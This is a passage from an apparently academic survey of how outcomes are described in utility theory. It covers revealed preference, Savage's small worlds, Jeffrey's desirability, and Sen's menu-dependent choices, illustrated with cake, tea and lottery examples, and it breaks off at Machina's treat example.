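Lehtinen agrees that the payoffs in a game should include everything that motivates the players, but he points out that preferences and beliefs may not settle what the players do. When two drivers meet on a narrow lane, both want to avoid a crash, and neither may care which side they pass on. Game theorists have to add a solution concept, a rule about which combinations of choices to expect. Some of what moves people might belong in that rule instead of in their preferences, in which case it would be a mistake to put everything that affects a choice into the preferences.

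Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different agents. A wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile, though for different physical reasons. In the same way, a person, a committee and a robot might all prefer one thing to another. Hausman accepts this, and now says his account covers only human preferences. A disposition is not the same as the behaviour it leads to, since a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, so Guala's view also avoids the definitional circle.

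Johanna Thoma has defended the behavioural view against Hausman in two papers. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) responds to cases like the pizzerias by allowing beliefs into the description of the options. Tony thought that Vesuvio was closed, so on this account he chose Bella Napoli from a menu that didn't include Vesuvio, and his choice doesn't reveal which he prefers. Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent are then no longer making the same choice, and that nobody can tell from their behaviour what either of them chose.

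Thoma would include a feature in the description of an option whenever the agent would choose differently if she thought it was absent. Beck also objects that the obvious reason why only some features make a difference is that the agent cares about those features. An economist would therefore need to know what motivates her before he could say what she had chosen, so he would in effect be relying on her preferences. Broome's rule for separating outcomes faces a related worry about circularity, because it relies on judgements about which preferences are rational.

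Thoma's other argument is more troubling for anyone who wants complete descriptions. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) imagines a child who swaps one card showing a mythical creature for another. If we asked why she picked that card and she said "because I preferred it", we would think she was making fun of us. Listing every feature of the card and the situation wouldn't help, because we still wouldn't know which features she liked and which she put up with. We want to hear that the card completes a set, or that the creature is useful in a game.

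The explanations that satisfy us mention fairly general desires. Thoma has coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her wish to stay calm could explain many other things she does, but a preference for tea on a day with a meeting, when there is enough milk left and she isn't late, applies on very few occasions. She also doubts that people form such detailed preferences when they are half awake and making coffee. She concludes that economists should treat the detailed preferences as a record of choices, and use it to infer the general desires behind them.

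Hausman replies that economists don't need such detailed descriptions in practice. To predict what Thoma will drink, it may be enough to distinguish coffee when she needs to be calm from coffee when she doesn't. A record of choices is no more detailed. It lists coffee on one day and tea on the next, and an economist who relies on it will be surprised when she has tea because of a sore throat.

Hausman also asks whether the choices are actual or hypothetical. He says he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means having chosen it over bran flakes, he has no preference. If it means never having chosen bran flakes when toast was available, he prefers toast to bran flakes and also bran flakes to toast. Thoma can avoid this by appealing to what Hausman would choose. Hausman answers that a disposition to choose toast if he believed he had the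 choice is already a mental preference.

That seems hasty, since he has agreed with Guala that committees can have preferences too. But the charge of circularity doesn't depend on who is right about this. What someone would choose is different from what she did choose, so a behavioural theory about dispositions doesn't have to explain a choice by citing that same choice.

How much such a theory can explain is a separate question. Thoma quotes the economist Ian Little, who wrote in 1949 that a map of England explains the terrain, although the map-maker worked only from the terrain. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2020) develops a similar idea, that we explain a choice by fitting it into a wider pattern. This is a reasonable sense of "explain", but a weaker one than Hausman wants, since a map can help a walker predict where the river bends next without being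 the reason it bends.

In a later paper, Vredenburgh argues that dispositions to choose can also be causes, using a 1971 model by the economist Thomas Schelling as an example. In the model, two groups, say dogs and cats, live on a grid. Each animal stays where it is if a large enough share of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square where this is true. When the groups are about the same size, the grid stays mixed if the required share is below a third and becomes segregated if it is above that. The animals' rules for moving explain the segregation, whatever their reasons for following them. Vredenburgh allows that such rules are much less good at explaining why one particular dog moved.

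### From one choice to another

Beck discusses a case in which a preference inferred from one choice predicts a different one. A woman takes coffee when she could have had tea, so we infer that coffee has a higher utility for her. We then offer her two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives her coffee on heads and nothing on tails, and the second gives her tea on heads and nothing on tails. The utility of getting nothing cancels out, so the first gamble's expected utility is higher by

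½ × (utility of coffee − utility of tea),

which is positive. We should therefore expect her to take the first gamble.

She might not take the gamble, so this is a real prediction. If she does take it, we can explain her choice by her preference for coffee. Our evidence for that preference comes from an earlier occasion, so we don't have to rely on the choice we are explaining. We had no such support when we first explained why she took coffee over tea, but the gamble now provides some, because each choice is evidence for a preference that helps to explain the other.

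The example also makes it harder to believe that preferences are just patterns of actual choices. Beck asks why the first choice should be a guide to the second. Suppose she reaches for the coffee, but someone knocks her arm and she ends up with the tea. We would still expect her to take the gamble on coffee. A lasting preference for coffee seems to produce both choices, rather than the first producing the second. A strict behaviourist could reply that picking up the tea by accident wasn't a choice, but he would then have to say what makes a movement a choice without mentioning what she wanted.

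Beck makes a similar point about Thoma's mornings. Suppose we see her only on days when she has no meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would summarise everything we had seen. But it would misdescribe what motivates her, and we would find this out on the day of her next important meeting.

The prediction about the gamble depends on treating coffee as the same outcome whether she picks it directly or wins it on a coin toss. If we describe each cup by the menu it came from, we cannot use her first choice to predict the second. The only possible evidence that she prefers this coffee, from this menu, is then the choice we were trying to explain.

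## The charge that a complete model would be as large as the world

Describing each cup of coffee by the menu it came from also makes the list of outcomes much longer. Even without menu tags, the list can be enormous if every outcome has to include everything that matters to the agent. Critics therefore object that a complete utility function is too big to be a model. They argue that a model helps people think because it leaves things out, so a ranking that takes in every consideration is only a second copy of the world.

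The charge is usually illustrated with a full-scale map. In Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), a character describes a country whose map-makers made larger and larger maps until they reached a scale of a mile to the mile. They never unfolded the last one, because farmers complained that it would block out the sun, so they used the country itself as the map. A map is useful to a walker only because it is smaller than the country it shows. The economist Joan Robinson wrote in 1962 that a model containing all the variety of reality would be no more use than a map at a scale of one to one. She meant economic models in general, but the point also applies to utility functions.

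### From "everything that matters" to "everything"

The argument wrongly equates including everything that matters to the agent with including everything. Mamou gives the example of choosing between an Italian restaurant and an evening at home. His description should cover whether the restaurant is open and whether it serves tiramisu, but only to the extent that he cares about these things. It needn't cover the number of tiles on the restaurant's roof. He ranks two worlds that differ only in their roof tiles equally, so he can treat them as one outcome.

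The number of outcomes depends on how many differences the agent cares about. If someone cared only about money, her ranking of all possible worlds would just be a ranking of sums of money.

A critic could reply that almost anything can become relevant. The tiles matter if one is about to fall on Mamou's head. But they matter because he would be hurt, and an outcome can include "he is hurt" without mentioning tiles. He needs some idea of how likely he is to be hurt, but not a separate utility for every way it could happen. Many people also care how things come about, and for them the list of outcomes can't be shortened as much.

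A total ranking also leaves out how the agent arrived at it. Nobody could tell from Jack's ranking of one scoop of ice cream against two whether his diet or his elegant suit had decided it. A complete ranking therefore leaves some things out, but it might still be far too large to use, and we have to count its entries to find out.

### How large is a ranking?

Suppose Ana is looking for a flat and cares about ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a balcony and whether the street is quiet. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If she is never indifferent between two of them, she could rank them in 1,024 × 1,023 × … × 1 ways. Identifying one of these rankings takes about 8,770 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A computer could store that easily, but Ana could not work through it. With twenty features there would be over a million combinations, and a ranking would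 take about 19 million bits.

But if each feature adds a fixed amount to a flat's utility, whatever its other features are, Ana's preferences are additive and ten weights are enough to represent them. She can work out the utility of any flat by adding up the weights of its features, such as 3 for a balcony and 5 for a quiet street.

A weight can have any number of decimal places, so ten weights can't be compared directly with 8,770 bits. But most of the decimals make no difference to the ranking. When Ana compares two flats, she can ignore any feature they share, which leaves only 29,524 different comparisons. Varying the ten weights can produce fewer than 2¹¹⁷ different sets of results for these comparisons, so 117 bits are enough to identify any additive ranking without ties.

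Real preferences are rarely this simple. A balcony may be worth less on a noisy street, just as a tennis racket was worth less to Savage's picnicker if his friends were going swimming. The model can allow for this with an adjustment for each pair of features, and it grows accordingly:

| Ana's preferences over the 1,024 flats | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Each feature counts separately | 10 |
| Each pair of features may also interact | 55 |
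| Any combination of features may interact | 1,023 |

All three models describe the flats in the same detail. The difference in size comes from structure in her preferences. Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee this structure, so a theorist who wants a small model has to find it in the agent's preferences or assume it.

Tagging each option with the menu it appears on removes the structure that makes a utility function shorter than a list of choices. Each of ten options appears on 512 menus, so tagging turns ten options into 5,120 tagged ones. Without tags, about 22 bits identify a ranking of the ten options. With tags, any pattern of choice is possible, and identifying one takes about 2,290 bits, exactly as many as listing the agent's choice from every menu, so the charge is correct in this case.

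A much smaller model is enough for the diner who switched from salmon to steak. He cares about the longer menu only because he infers from it that the kitchen is good. If there are ten dishes, and each can come from a good kitchen or a poor one, he has only twenty outcomes to rank, and they include everything that matters to him.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage knew that nobody could apply his theory to everything at once. He defined a state of the world as a description that leaves nothing relevant out, but he allowed the "world" to be as small as an egg. If someone is interested in the only brown egg in a dozen, the world can be that egg, and its two states are good and rotten. If the world is the whole dozen, it has 2¹² = 4,096 states, and the brown egg is rotten in 2,048 of them. The smaller world sorts all 4,096 states into two groups and ignores the differences within each group.

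Savage considered using a single world, the entire history of the universe, for all purposes, since a larger world does no harm in principle. His main objection was that the idea was vague, and he suspected that nobody could make it precise without making it less than universal.

Even a small decision problem can grow quickly as more detail is included. In Savage's example, a man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl. He can break a sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. There are two states, because the egg is either good or rotten. If he also isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, there are four. And if he wants to plan for a ruined omelette, "break it into the bowl" has to be split into several plans, such as "break it into the bowl, and if the omelette is ruined, have toast".

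Savage associated this way of deciding with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, it would require a person to choose a policy now for every detail of the rest of his life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human ability. He thought people couldn't even plan a picnic or play chess this way.

The opposing proverb is "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Savage thought that people who follow it still look before they leap, but in a world they have made artificially small. He could not give rules for choosing a small world, and believed the choice might always depend on judgement and experience.

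Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that many of Savage's successors have forgotten this restriction. On his reading, a person reaches consistent preferences and beliefs by making snap judgements, checking them against each other and revising them until they are consistent. She can finish only if her world is small enough for her to consider in advance everything she might learn. Binmore compares people who apply the theory everywhere with people who use Euclid's geometry on a globe. The angles of a small triangle on the ground add up to 180 degrees as nearly as anyone can measure, but those of a very large one add up to noticeably more.

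Savage therefore replies to the objection about size that people should apply the theory to small models. That helps only if a small model leads to the same decisions as a large one would, and Savage found a problem with this condition.

Savage imagined a man called Jones choosing between lottery tickets, with a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars among the prizes. In the small world, "a convertible" is an outcome. In the grand world, his name for the full situation, winning a convertible is itself a gamble, because its value to Jones depends on things the small world leaves out. For example, Jones would have little use for a car if illness in the family were about to leave him short of money.

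A numerical example shows what can go wrong. Suppose Jones thinks a hot summer and a wet one are equally likely. A convertible has a utility of 9 for him in a hot summer and 3 in a wet one, and winning nothing has a utility of 0. A ticket that wins the convertible if the summer is hot is then worth ½ × 9 = 4.5 to him, and a ticket that wins it if the summer is wet is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5.

Suppose an economist models Jones with a single utility for "a convertible", set at its average of 6. To make the first ticket worth 4.5, the economist has to give a hot summer a probability of 4.5 ÷ 6 = ¾. This also gives the second ticket its correct value, ¼ × 6 = 1.5. The model fits Jones's preferences between the tickets perfectly, and Jones hasn't broken any axiom, but the model is wrong about what he believes.

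Savage derived the general formula. If P(B) is the grand-world probability of an event B, the small-world probability is

P(B) × (average advantage of the better prize if B happens) ÷ (its average advantage overall).

For Jones this is ½ × 9 ÷ 6 = ¾. Savage was surprised to find that the small world's utilities are always correct, so only its probabilities can be wrong. The probabilities are also correct if the advantage of one prize over another doesn't depend on the event. This is a safe assumption for numbers drawn from a drum, which make no difference to the rest of Jones's life, but not for the weather.

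Checking the assumption seems to require the grand world, which the small world was supposed to replace. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he had no usable test for whether a small world was sound, and he considered that "ground for caution".

Conviction narrative theory, a rival to probabilistic theories of decision, faces the same difficulty. It holds that people make decisions by telling themselves stories about the future and noticing how they feel about them. Its supporters criticise probabilistic theories for failing to deal with grand-world problems. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, accuses them of a double standard, because they judge their own theory by how it deals with small-world problems. This seems fair, since someone who imagines her future in a new job also has to decide what to put in the story, and her feelings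 about it may be a poor guide if she leaves out the commute.

### Jeffrey's averaging rule

Jones's case went wrong because the economist gave "a convertible" the same utility in every summer. Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which people rank propositions, has no such requirement. Jeffrey called the utility of a proposition its desirability. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability V of "A or B" is

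V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)].

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probability.

Suppose Jones is considering the proposition that he buys a car. There is a probability of 0.09 that he buys one and no emergency follows, which has a desirability of 10. There is a probability of 0.01 that he buys one and an emergency follows, which has a desirability of −20. The desirability of buying a car is then

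(0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × −20) ÷ 0.10 = 7.

He could describe the emergency in more detail by dividing it into a mild one, with a probability of 0.006 and a desirability of −10, and a severe one, with a probability of 0.004 and a desirability of −35. Weighted by probability, these average to −20, so the desirability of buying a car is still 7. The answer stays the same however finely he divides the possibilities, provided that each coarse value is the weighted average of the finer ones.

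The philosopher James Joyce, who proposed the test for whether an outcome is detailed enough, used this property in 1999 to explain when a small-world decision is sound. Roughly, it is sound if the agent would make the same decision after working through the problem in full detail. She can't do that work, but she can treat her coarse values as her best estimates of the average of the finer ones, and revise them if she thinks of something that would change that average. For example, if Jones remembers that his mother is ill, he should raise the probability of an emergency, and the value of 7 will be too high.

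So a person can value a coarse description without listing the worlds in which it is true. This is a good reply to the objection about size, but it has a limitation, which Mongin and Baccelli (2020) explain in detail in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*. The theorem that derives desirabilities and probabilities from preferences, proved by Ethan Bolker, applies only if every proposition that could be true can be divided endlessly. Jones can use the averaging rule with three propositions, but to measure his desirabilities by Bolker's method we would need his preferences among infinitely many. The versions of the theorem for finite collections don't show that the desirabilities and probabilities are unique.

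Bolker's theorem also gives every proposition except a contradiction a probability above zero, which Mongin and Baccelli find hard to accept. Unless desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, an agent's preferences are compatible with more than one set of probabilities. Savage worried that a small world might give us the wrong probabilities for Jones. In Jeffrey's theory, Jones's preferences may not determine which probabilities are right. Joyce solved this by adding a separate ranking of propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are. Mongin and Baccelli regard that as a departure from the main tradition in decision theory, in which theorists try to derive beliefs from preferences alone. This departure matters less to anyone who already accepts that we can learn what Jones believes about the weather by asking him.

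### Utility functions over whole universes

Some people take "everything" literally. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski criticises a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, a rational agent has a utility for each world, and a computer could in principle calculate that utility from the physical description. Demski had met the view mostly in conversation and admits that he may be attacking a straw man.

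One of his objections is that people don't care about particles as such. If the description of a world lists only quarks, and the agent cares about beauty, her utility function has to include a method for finding beauty in that list. The function would have to contain much of what she knows about the world as well as what she wants from it.

In his other objection, you get 10 units of utility if you ever press a button and −10 if you never do, and you may press it on any day. We can write each possible history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day you press the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that reads the string can output 10 when it finds a 1. But if you never press the button, the program reads zeros forever and never outputs −10. No program can calculate this utility function from complete histories, although the preference is easy to understand.

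In Jeffrey's theory, the agent needs only a probability that she will ever press the button and doesn't have to evaluate complete histories. Suppose she starts with a probability of ½ that she never will, ¼ that she will on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. Her expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × −10 = 0. If she doesn't press it on the first day, the probability of "never" rises to ⅔ and her expected utility falls to about −3.3. After a second day without a press, it falls to −6. These sums are easy, and they give her a good reason to press the button straight away.

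Demski concludes that utilities should attach directly to the events an agent can think about. The averaging rule requires these utilities to be consistent with one another, but the agent doesn't have to derive them from the utilities of worlds. Complete worlds may not even exist, since it may always be possible to add another fact to a description.

A critical review published with the essay accepts its objection about quarks but not its remedy. Demski doesn't explain what language the propositions are in, or how the agent should revise their values as she learns more. The reviewer thinks a utility function could simply be about people or paperclips from the start. The button example also depends on convenient probabilities. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random, and you press the button only if the program eventually stops. No computer can calculate the probability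 of that, so the agent can't work out her expected utility.

Demski's argument counts against anyone who thinks that fully describing an outcome means describing a universe. But the reviewer seems to be right that it is no objection to utility functions in general, since none of Ana's ten weights concerns quarks and she can add them up in her head.

### How much detail a stable ranking needs

Thoma's morning choice between coffee and tea raises a similar problem. To cover all her choices with one ranking, her flatmate would have to keep adding circumstances, down to whether there is a tea drinker in the house whom Thoma wants to impress. Economists can't simply model people as choosing between apples and oranges either, because the choices will look inconsistent when the season or the price of other goods changes.

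The more situations a single ranking covers, the more detailed its outcomes must be, up to the complete states of the world that Hausman described. Everyday explanations, by contrast, become more general by leaving details out.

Thoma also cites psychological research suggesting that people can choose well without evaluating whole outcomes. In one model, decision field theory, a person considers one aspect of an option at a time. Her attention shifts at random, each aspect adds to or subtracts from a running total, and she decides when the total reaches a threshold. She may never form an attitude to the outcome as a whole.

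*Reply to Hausman* (Thoma 2023) accepts Hausman's point that much coarser outcomes are often good enough in practice. But Thoma sees no guarantee that the level of detail that fits people's choices is also the level at which they have preferences in their minds. An economist may need to describe whole shopping baskets to get a consistent ranking, even if the shopper was thinking only about the price of fish.

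That seems right, but it doesn't show that the model has to be large. Ana can compare two flats she has never thought about, just as someone who has learned to multiply can work out 34 × 17 without having memorised the answer. She doesn't need 1,024 separate attitudes if a few general desires can produce the comparisons. The size of the model doesn't depend on whether we should call those comparisons mental preferences before she makes them.

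Some defenders of decision theory accept complete descriptions and say that people choose between "holistic outcomes", which reflect all of a person's values and every detail of the situation that affects her decision. On this view, apparent counterexamples to the axioms arise because theorists have described the outcomes too coarsely, and the axioms are beyond criticism as a logic of choice.

Describing outcomes holistically protects the axioms, but such outcomes, like those tagged with the menu they were chosen from, hardly ever occur twice. To predict one choice from another, we have to assume that some features count in the same way in both. If Ana turned down a flat on a noisy street last week, we expect her to be less keen on another noisy one because we think noise matters to her in much the same way wherever she lives, which we could not have learned from a longer description of either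 flat.

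## Putting the process of choosing into the outcome

Noise probably matters to Ana in much the same way in every flat, but some features of an option depend on what other options are available. Taking the same slice of cake can be modest if there are larger slices on the plate and greedy if it is the largest. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that, as a result, nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something besides the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

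### Cake and tea

Sen's first example is a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. She takes the medium slice when the plate holds a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when the plate holds only the small and the medium.

This violates contraction consistency, the rule about smaller menus. Removing the large slice leaves the medium slice on the plate, so she should take it again, but she takes the small one. No ranking of the three slices fits both choices, because the first requires medium to rank above small and the second requires the reverse.

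In the second example, a distant acquaintance invites a woman to tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. He then adds that they could also have some cocaine, and she decides to stay at home. Since she chooses home from the menu of tea, cocaine and home, she should still choose it when only cocaine is removed, but from the menu of tea and home she chooses tea.

Neither woman seems irrational, and we don't need to know much about them to understand what they did.

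### Following a norm and learning from the menu

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out a difference between the two examples. Nobody can explain the guest's concern without mentioning the other slices, since whether a slice is the largest depends on them. The visitor doesn't want to have tea with someone who takes cocaine. That concern has nothing to do with menus, though she happens to learn from the menu that her host takes it.

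One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the agent knew all the facts beforehand. If a friend had warned the visitor about her host, she would have turned down the tea whether or not the host also offered cocaine. But no information about the cake would lead the guest to take the same slice from both plates.

Good manners are not the only reason to care about the menu itself. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take another case from Luce and Raiffa, in which an arbitrator considers how far each party's share falls short of the most that party could have received. Suppose there are four possible settlements:

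| Settlement | First party gets | Second party gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 10 |

The arbitrator wants to minimize the larger of the two parties' shortfalls, measured from the most each could get. Either party could get 10 at first. B leaves both of them 5 short, C leaves the first party 6 short, and A and D each leave someone 10 short, so he chooses B. Then A becomes impossible, and the most the first party can get falls to 5. B now leaves the first party 0 short and the second 5 short, while C leaves them 1 and 3 short. He switches to C, although B is still available.

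### Culmination outcomes and comprehensive outcomes

In 1997 Sen introduced two terms that describe cases like the guest's. A culmination outcome is what someone ends up with, such as a medium slice of cake. According to Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, a comprehensive outcome combines the culmination outcome with the process that led to it. The process can include what else was available and who made the choice. In one of Sen's examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to take it herself. She ends up in the same chair either way, so the two cases have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes.

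In another of his examples, a reader likes the government's newspaper best when several papers are on sale, but stops buying it in protest if the government bans the others. The paper may be as good as before, but reading it now means going along with the ban.

Sen thinks that people who choose in this way are still maximising. He wrote that the polite guest's ranking of the slices varies with the menu, but that "for each menu there is a clear and cogent ordering". We could also give her a single ranking of comprehensive outcomes, with "the medium slice, leaving a larger one" first, "the small slice, leaving a larger one" second, and taking the largest slice last. Both ways of ranking lead to the same choices.

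She gives up contraction consistency over culmination outcomes. Osmani infers that conditions like this are neither necessary nor sufficient for maximising. Sen also gives up completeness. In his terminology, an option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. Someone who can't say whether it would be worse to lose the pyramids or the giant panda has no optimal choice about which to save, but either choice is maximal.

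This leaves maximisation with very little content of its own. The tagging proof showed that there is a suitable ranking for each menu whatever anyone chooses, so having one can't be much of an achievement. Sen gets the content from his view that rational people subject their choices, aims and values to reasoned scrutiny, so he would ask whether the guest could defend her ranking after thinking about it. That is a sensible question, but utility theory doesn't answer it.

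### A list of what the norm forbids

Several economists have tried to keep more of the standard theory than this. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, leave the slices as they are and add a list of what a norm forbids on each menu. For the polite guest, the list forbids the medium slice on the plate of two and the large slice on the plate of three. The only restriction on such lists is that they must permit at least one option on every menu.

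An agent's choices are rational relative to a norm if she always picks the best of the permitted options according to a single ranking. The guest's choices meet this condition because she always ranks larger slices above smaller ones and picks the largest she is permitted. From the plate of three she may take the small or the medium slice, so she takes the medium. From the plate of two she may take only the small one, so she takes that.

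Bossert and Suzumura also show how to test for such a ranking if we know the norm. Whenever the agent chooses one option when another was permitted, we record that the first is at least as good as the second. We then link these comparisons into chains. If the chains show that a permitted option is at least as good as every other permitted option on a menu, the test requires that she be willing to choose it from that menu. Her choices fit a ranking exactly when they pass this test. If the norm forbids nothing, the test is the same as the standard one for choices without norms.

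Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner proposed a more specific theory in 1996. Their chooser ranks the options, and if one is uniquely the largest, she sets it aside and takes the best of the rest. If two or more tie for largest, she takes one of those. So if the host adds a second large slice to the plate, the guest can have a large slice without being rude.

Bossert and Suzumura object that this rule covers few cases. Suppose a fruit bowl contains one apple and one orange, and the guest prefers apples. The rule requires her to take the orange, because the apple alone is at the top of her ranking. But good manners don't require this, since everyone else at the table may prefer oranges. They also found that the rule as worded lets the guest take either of two equally large slices, while the formula selects both.

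Their own theory has a different weakness, because its agent never breaks the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. He might take the last mango at a party, although he would never take the last pear. The theory also fits the arbitrator poorly, because he is weighing one shortfall against another and no settlement is forbidden.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore redescribe the options. They treat the same item chosen from two menus as two different options if the difference between the menus is relevant to the agent's concerns, and as one option otherwise. The last mango and one of many mangoes are then different options, so a ranking can put the last mango above an ordinary pear but the last pear below an ordinary mango. The theory is the standard one if no differences between menus are relevant, but it allows any pattern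 of choice if all of them are, because every option is then specific to its menu.

### Tea as a gamble

Walter Bossert dealt with the tea example in a paper of 2001, which Baccelli and Mongin examine in detail. He treats it as a choice under uncertainty. When the visitor first accepts, "tea" could turn out to be tea in a house without cocaine or tea in a house with it. After the host's second offer, only the latter is possible. Bossert therefore replaces each option with the set of outcomes it might lead to:

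| Menu | What tea could lead to | What she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| tea, home | tea without cocaine in the house, or tea with it | tea |
| tea, cocaine, home | tea with cocaine in the house | home |

Her choices fit a single ranking of these sets if she puts the uncertain tea above staying at home, and staying at home above tea in a house with cocaine.

Bossert's theory doesn't need probabilities, but they make the explanation's predictions easier to see. Suppose her utilities are 10 for tea in a house without cocaine, 6 for staying at home and 0 for tea in a house with cocaine. She should accept the first invitation if her probability that the house is free of cocaine is above 0.6. If a rumour lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected utility of tea falls to 5, and she should stay at home without waiting to hear what else is on offer.

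### Does the axiom do any work?

Baccelli and Mongin want a redescription to belong to a general theory, because a redescription that fits only one puzzle looks like an excuse. They think Bossert and Suzumura's theory of norms and Bossert's theory of uncertain options both meet this requirement, but they conclude that both preserve contraction consistency only vacuously.

In the theory of norms, the revised axiom applies only to options that the norm permits on the smaller menu. The medium slice is not permitted on the plate of two, so the axiom doesn't require the guest to take it. In the tea example, the uncertain tea on the first menu isn't on the second, so the first menu is no longer part of the second and the axiom doesn't apply.

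This is right about the menus in Sen's examples, but the axiom can still apply to other menus. Suppose the plate has four slices and the guest takes the second-largest. If someone removes the smallest slice, the norm still forbids the largest, and her first choice is still available and permitted. The revised axiom then requires her to take it again, so switching to the third-largest would violate the axiom.

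Another redescription makes the axiom apply to Sen's own plates. If we describe the slices only by their rank in size, the plate of two has a largest and a second-largest slice, and the plate of three has both of these and a smallest. Baccelli and Mongin count this as another vacuous rescue. This seems mistaken, because the axiom does apply here: the shorter list is part of the longer one, and the guest takes the second-largest slice from both. A better objection is that these descriptions leave out how much cake she gets, which she presumably cares about.

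### A moral version

Some philosophers think moral beliefs create a harder problem for the axiom, which they usually call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a businesswoman can either open a factory with poor working conditions in a very poor town or open none. She believes opening it is permissible, since the workers would be better off, and she opens it. But she believes it would be wrong to open that factory if she could open one with good conditions instead. If she had that third option, she would open neither factory, because the good one would cost more than she is willing to pay and she thinks she has no duty to open any.

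She chooses no factory from the menu of three and the bad factory from the menu of two, which violates contraction consistency. The obvious repair is to treat "opening the bad factory permissibly" and "opening the bad factory wrongly" as different options. The philosophers who raise the case object that the two differ only in whether another option is available, and the axiom was supposed to stop that from mattering. If we split options for this reason, we can no longer use her choices between pairs of options to work out what she will choose from a longer menu.

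The repair also implies that she cares about permissibility as such, when she may be thinking only about the workers. And it makes her hard to compare with people who have different moral views. If two collectors disagree about whether a vase is a genuine Ming, we can ask each how much they would want it if it were genuine, because both can imagine that. But the businesswoman thinks it is impossible to open the bad factory permissibly when the good one is available. If her partner thinks opening it is permissible, we can't find out whether they have the same preferences by asking her to rank opening it permissibly.

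These are good reasons to doubt that the axiom explains her behaviour. But anyone who knows her moral view can still predict that she will open the bad factory if the good one becomes impossible, for example because the only suitable site has been sold.

### Norms stated in advance

If we know the norm beforehand, we can make predictions that we couldn't make by adding tags afterwards. In the cake example, four slices of different sizes give eleven possible plates with at least two slices, and there are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 ways to choose one slice from each plate.

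| What we assume about the guest | Patterns of choice allowed |
|---|---|
| Every slice has a tag for its plate | 20,736 |
| She has one ranking, in which a slice may count differently when it is the largest on the plate | 104 |
| She has one ranking of the four slices | 24 |
| She never takes the largest slice and has one ranking of the others | 6 |

The approach of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in the second row, allows her to break the norm if she likes a slice enough, but it still excludes more than 99 per cent of the patterns. Bossert and Suzumura's theory, in the last row, allows fewer patterns than the standard theory. Most of the reduction comes from the norm of never taking the largest slice, which by itself reduces the 20,736 patterns to 48. The single ranking then reduces the 48 to 6.

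We lose these predictions if we can choose the norm after seeing what she takes. Whichever slice it is, we can say that a norm forbade all the others, so she always takes the best permitted slice because it is the only one. Like the tags, a norm chosen this way fits anything she does, so it can't predict what she will take from a new plate.

We also can't identify the right norm from an agent's choices alone. Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, uses Bossert and Suzumura's theory to work out when exactly one norm makes an agent's choices rational. The norm is never unique if she picks a single item from each menu and every menu has at least two. One norm that fits all her choices forbids everything she didn't take. Another permits one more item on one menu, and it also fits if we rank that item below the one she took there.

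*Choice, norms and revealed preference* looks at agents who apply a norm and another rule of choice one after the other. Their final choices may or may not fit a ranking, so knowing only that an agent follows some norm isn't enough to tell whether her choices fit one. The article therefore recommends studying particular kinds of norm instead of norms in general.

Bossert and Suzumura say their theory reconciles the standard approach with Sen's criticism. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think the theory supports Sen, because an economist can't list the forbidden options until he knows which norm the agent cares about. If her choices violate an axiom, either she is inconsistent or he has described her options badly, and he can't tell which from her choices alone. He can conclude only that, if his account of her concerns is correct and complete, she is inconsistent.

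They seem to be right about this, but besides observing her choices, the economist can ask her why she left the large slice. Good manners are also easier to check than a private taste, because he can watch whether the other guests leave it too and whether anyone looks annoyed when a child takes it.

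## Putting fairness into the outcome

When two people want the last slice of cake, they often toss a coin. This is a harder case for utility theory than the polite guest. The toss seems valuable because it gives both people a chance, but expected utility theory normally uses chances only to weight outcomes.

The problem began as an objection to John Harsanyi, who argued in 1955 that a society's welfare is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. He assumed that society's preferences should satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) replied with a case of two people, only one of whom can be well off. If society is indifferent about which person that is, the axioms make it indifferent between tossing a coin and favouring the first person. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it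 gives the second person a fair chance. He accepted the sure-thing principle for individuals, who can reasonably care only about final results, but not for societies, which also care how they reach those results.

### One treat and two children

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina gave a family version of the problem. A mother has one treat, which she can't divide, and two children, whom we can call Ann and Ben. She is indifferent between Ann getting it and Ben getting it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright.

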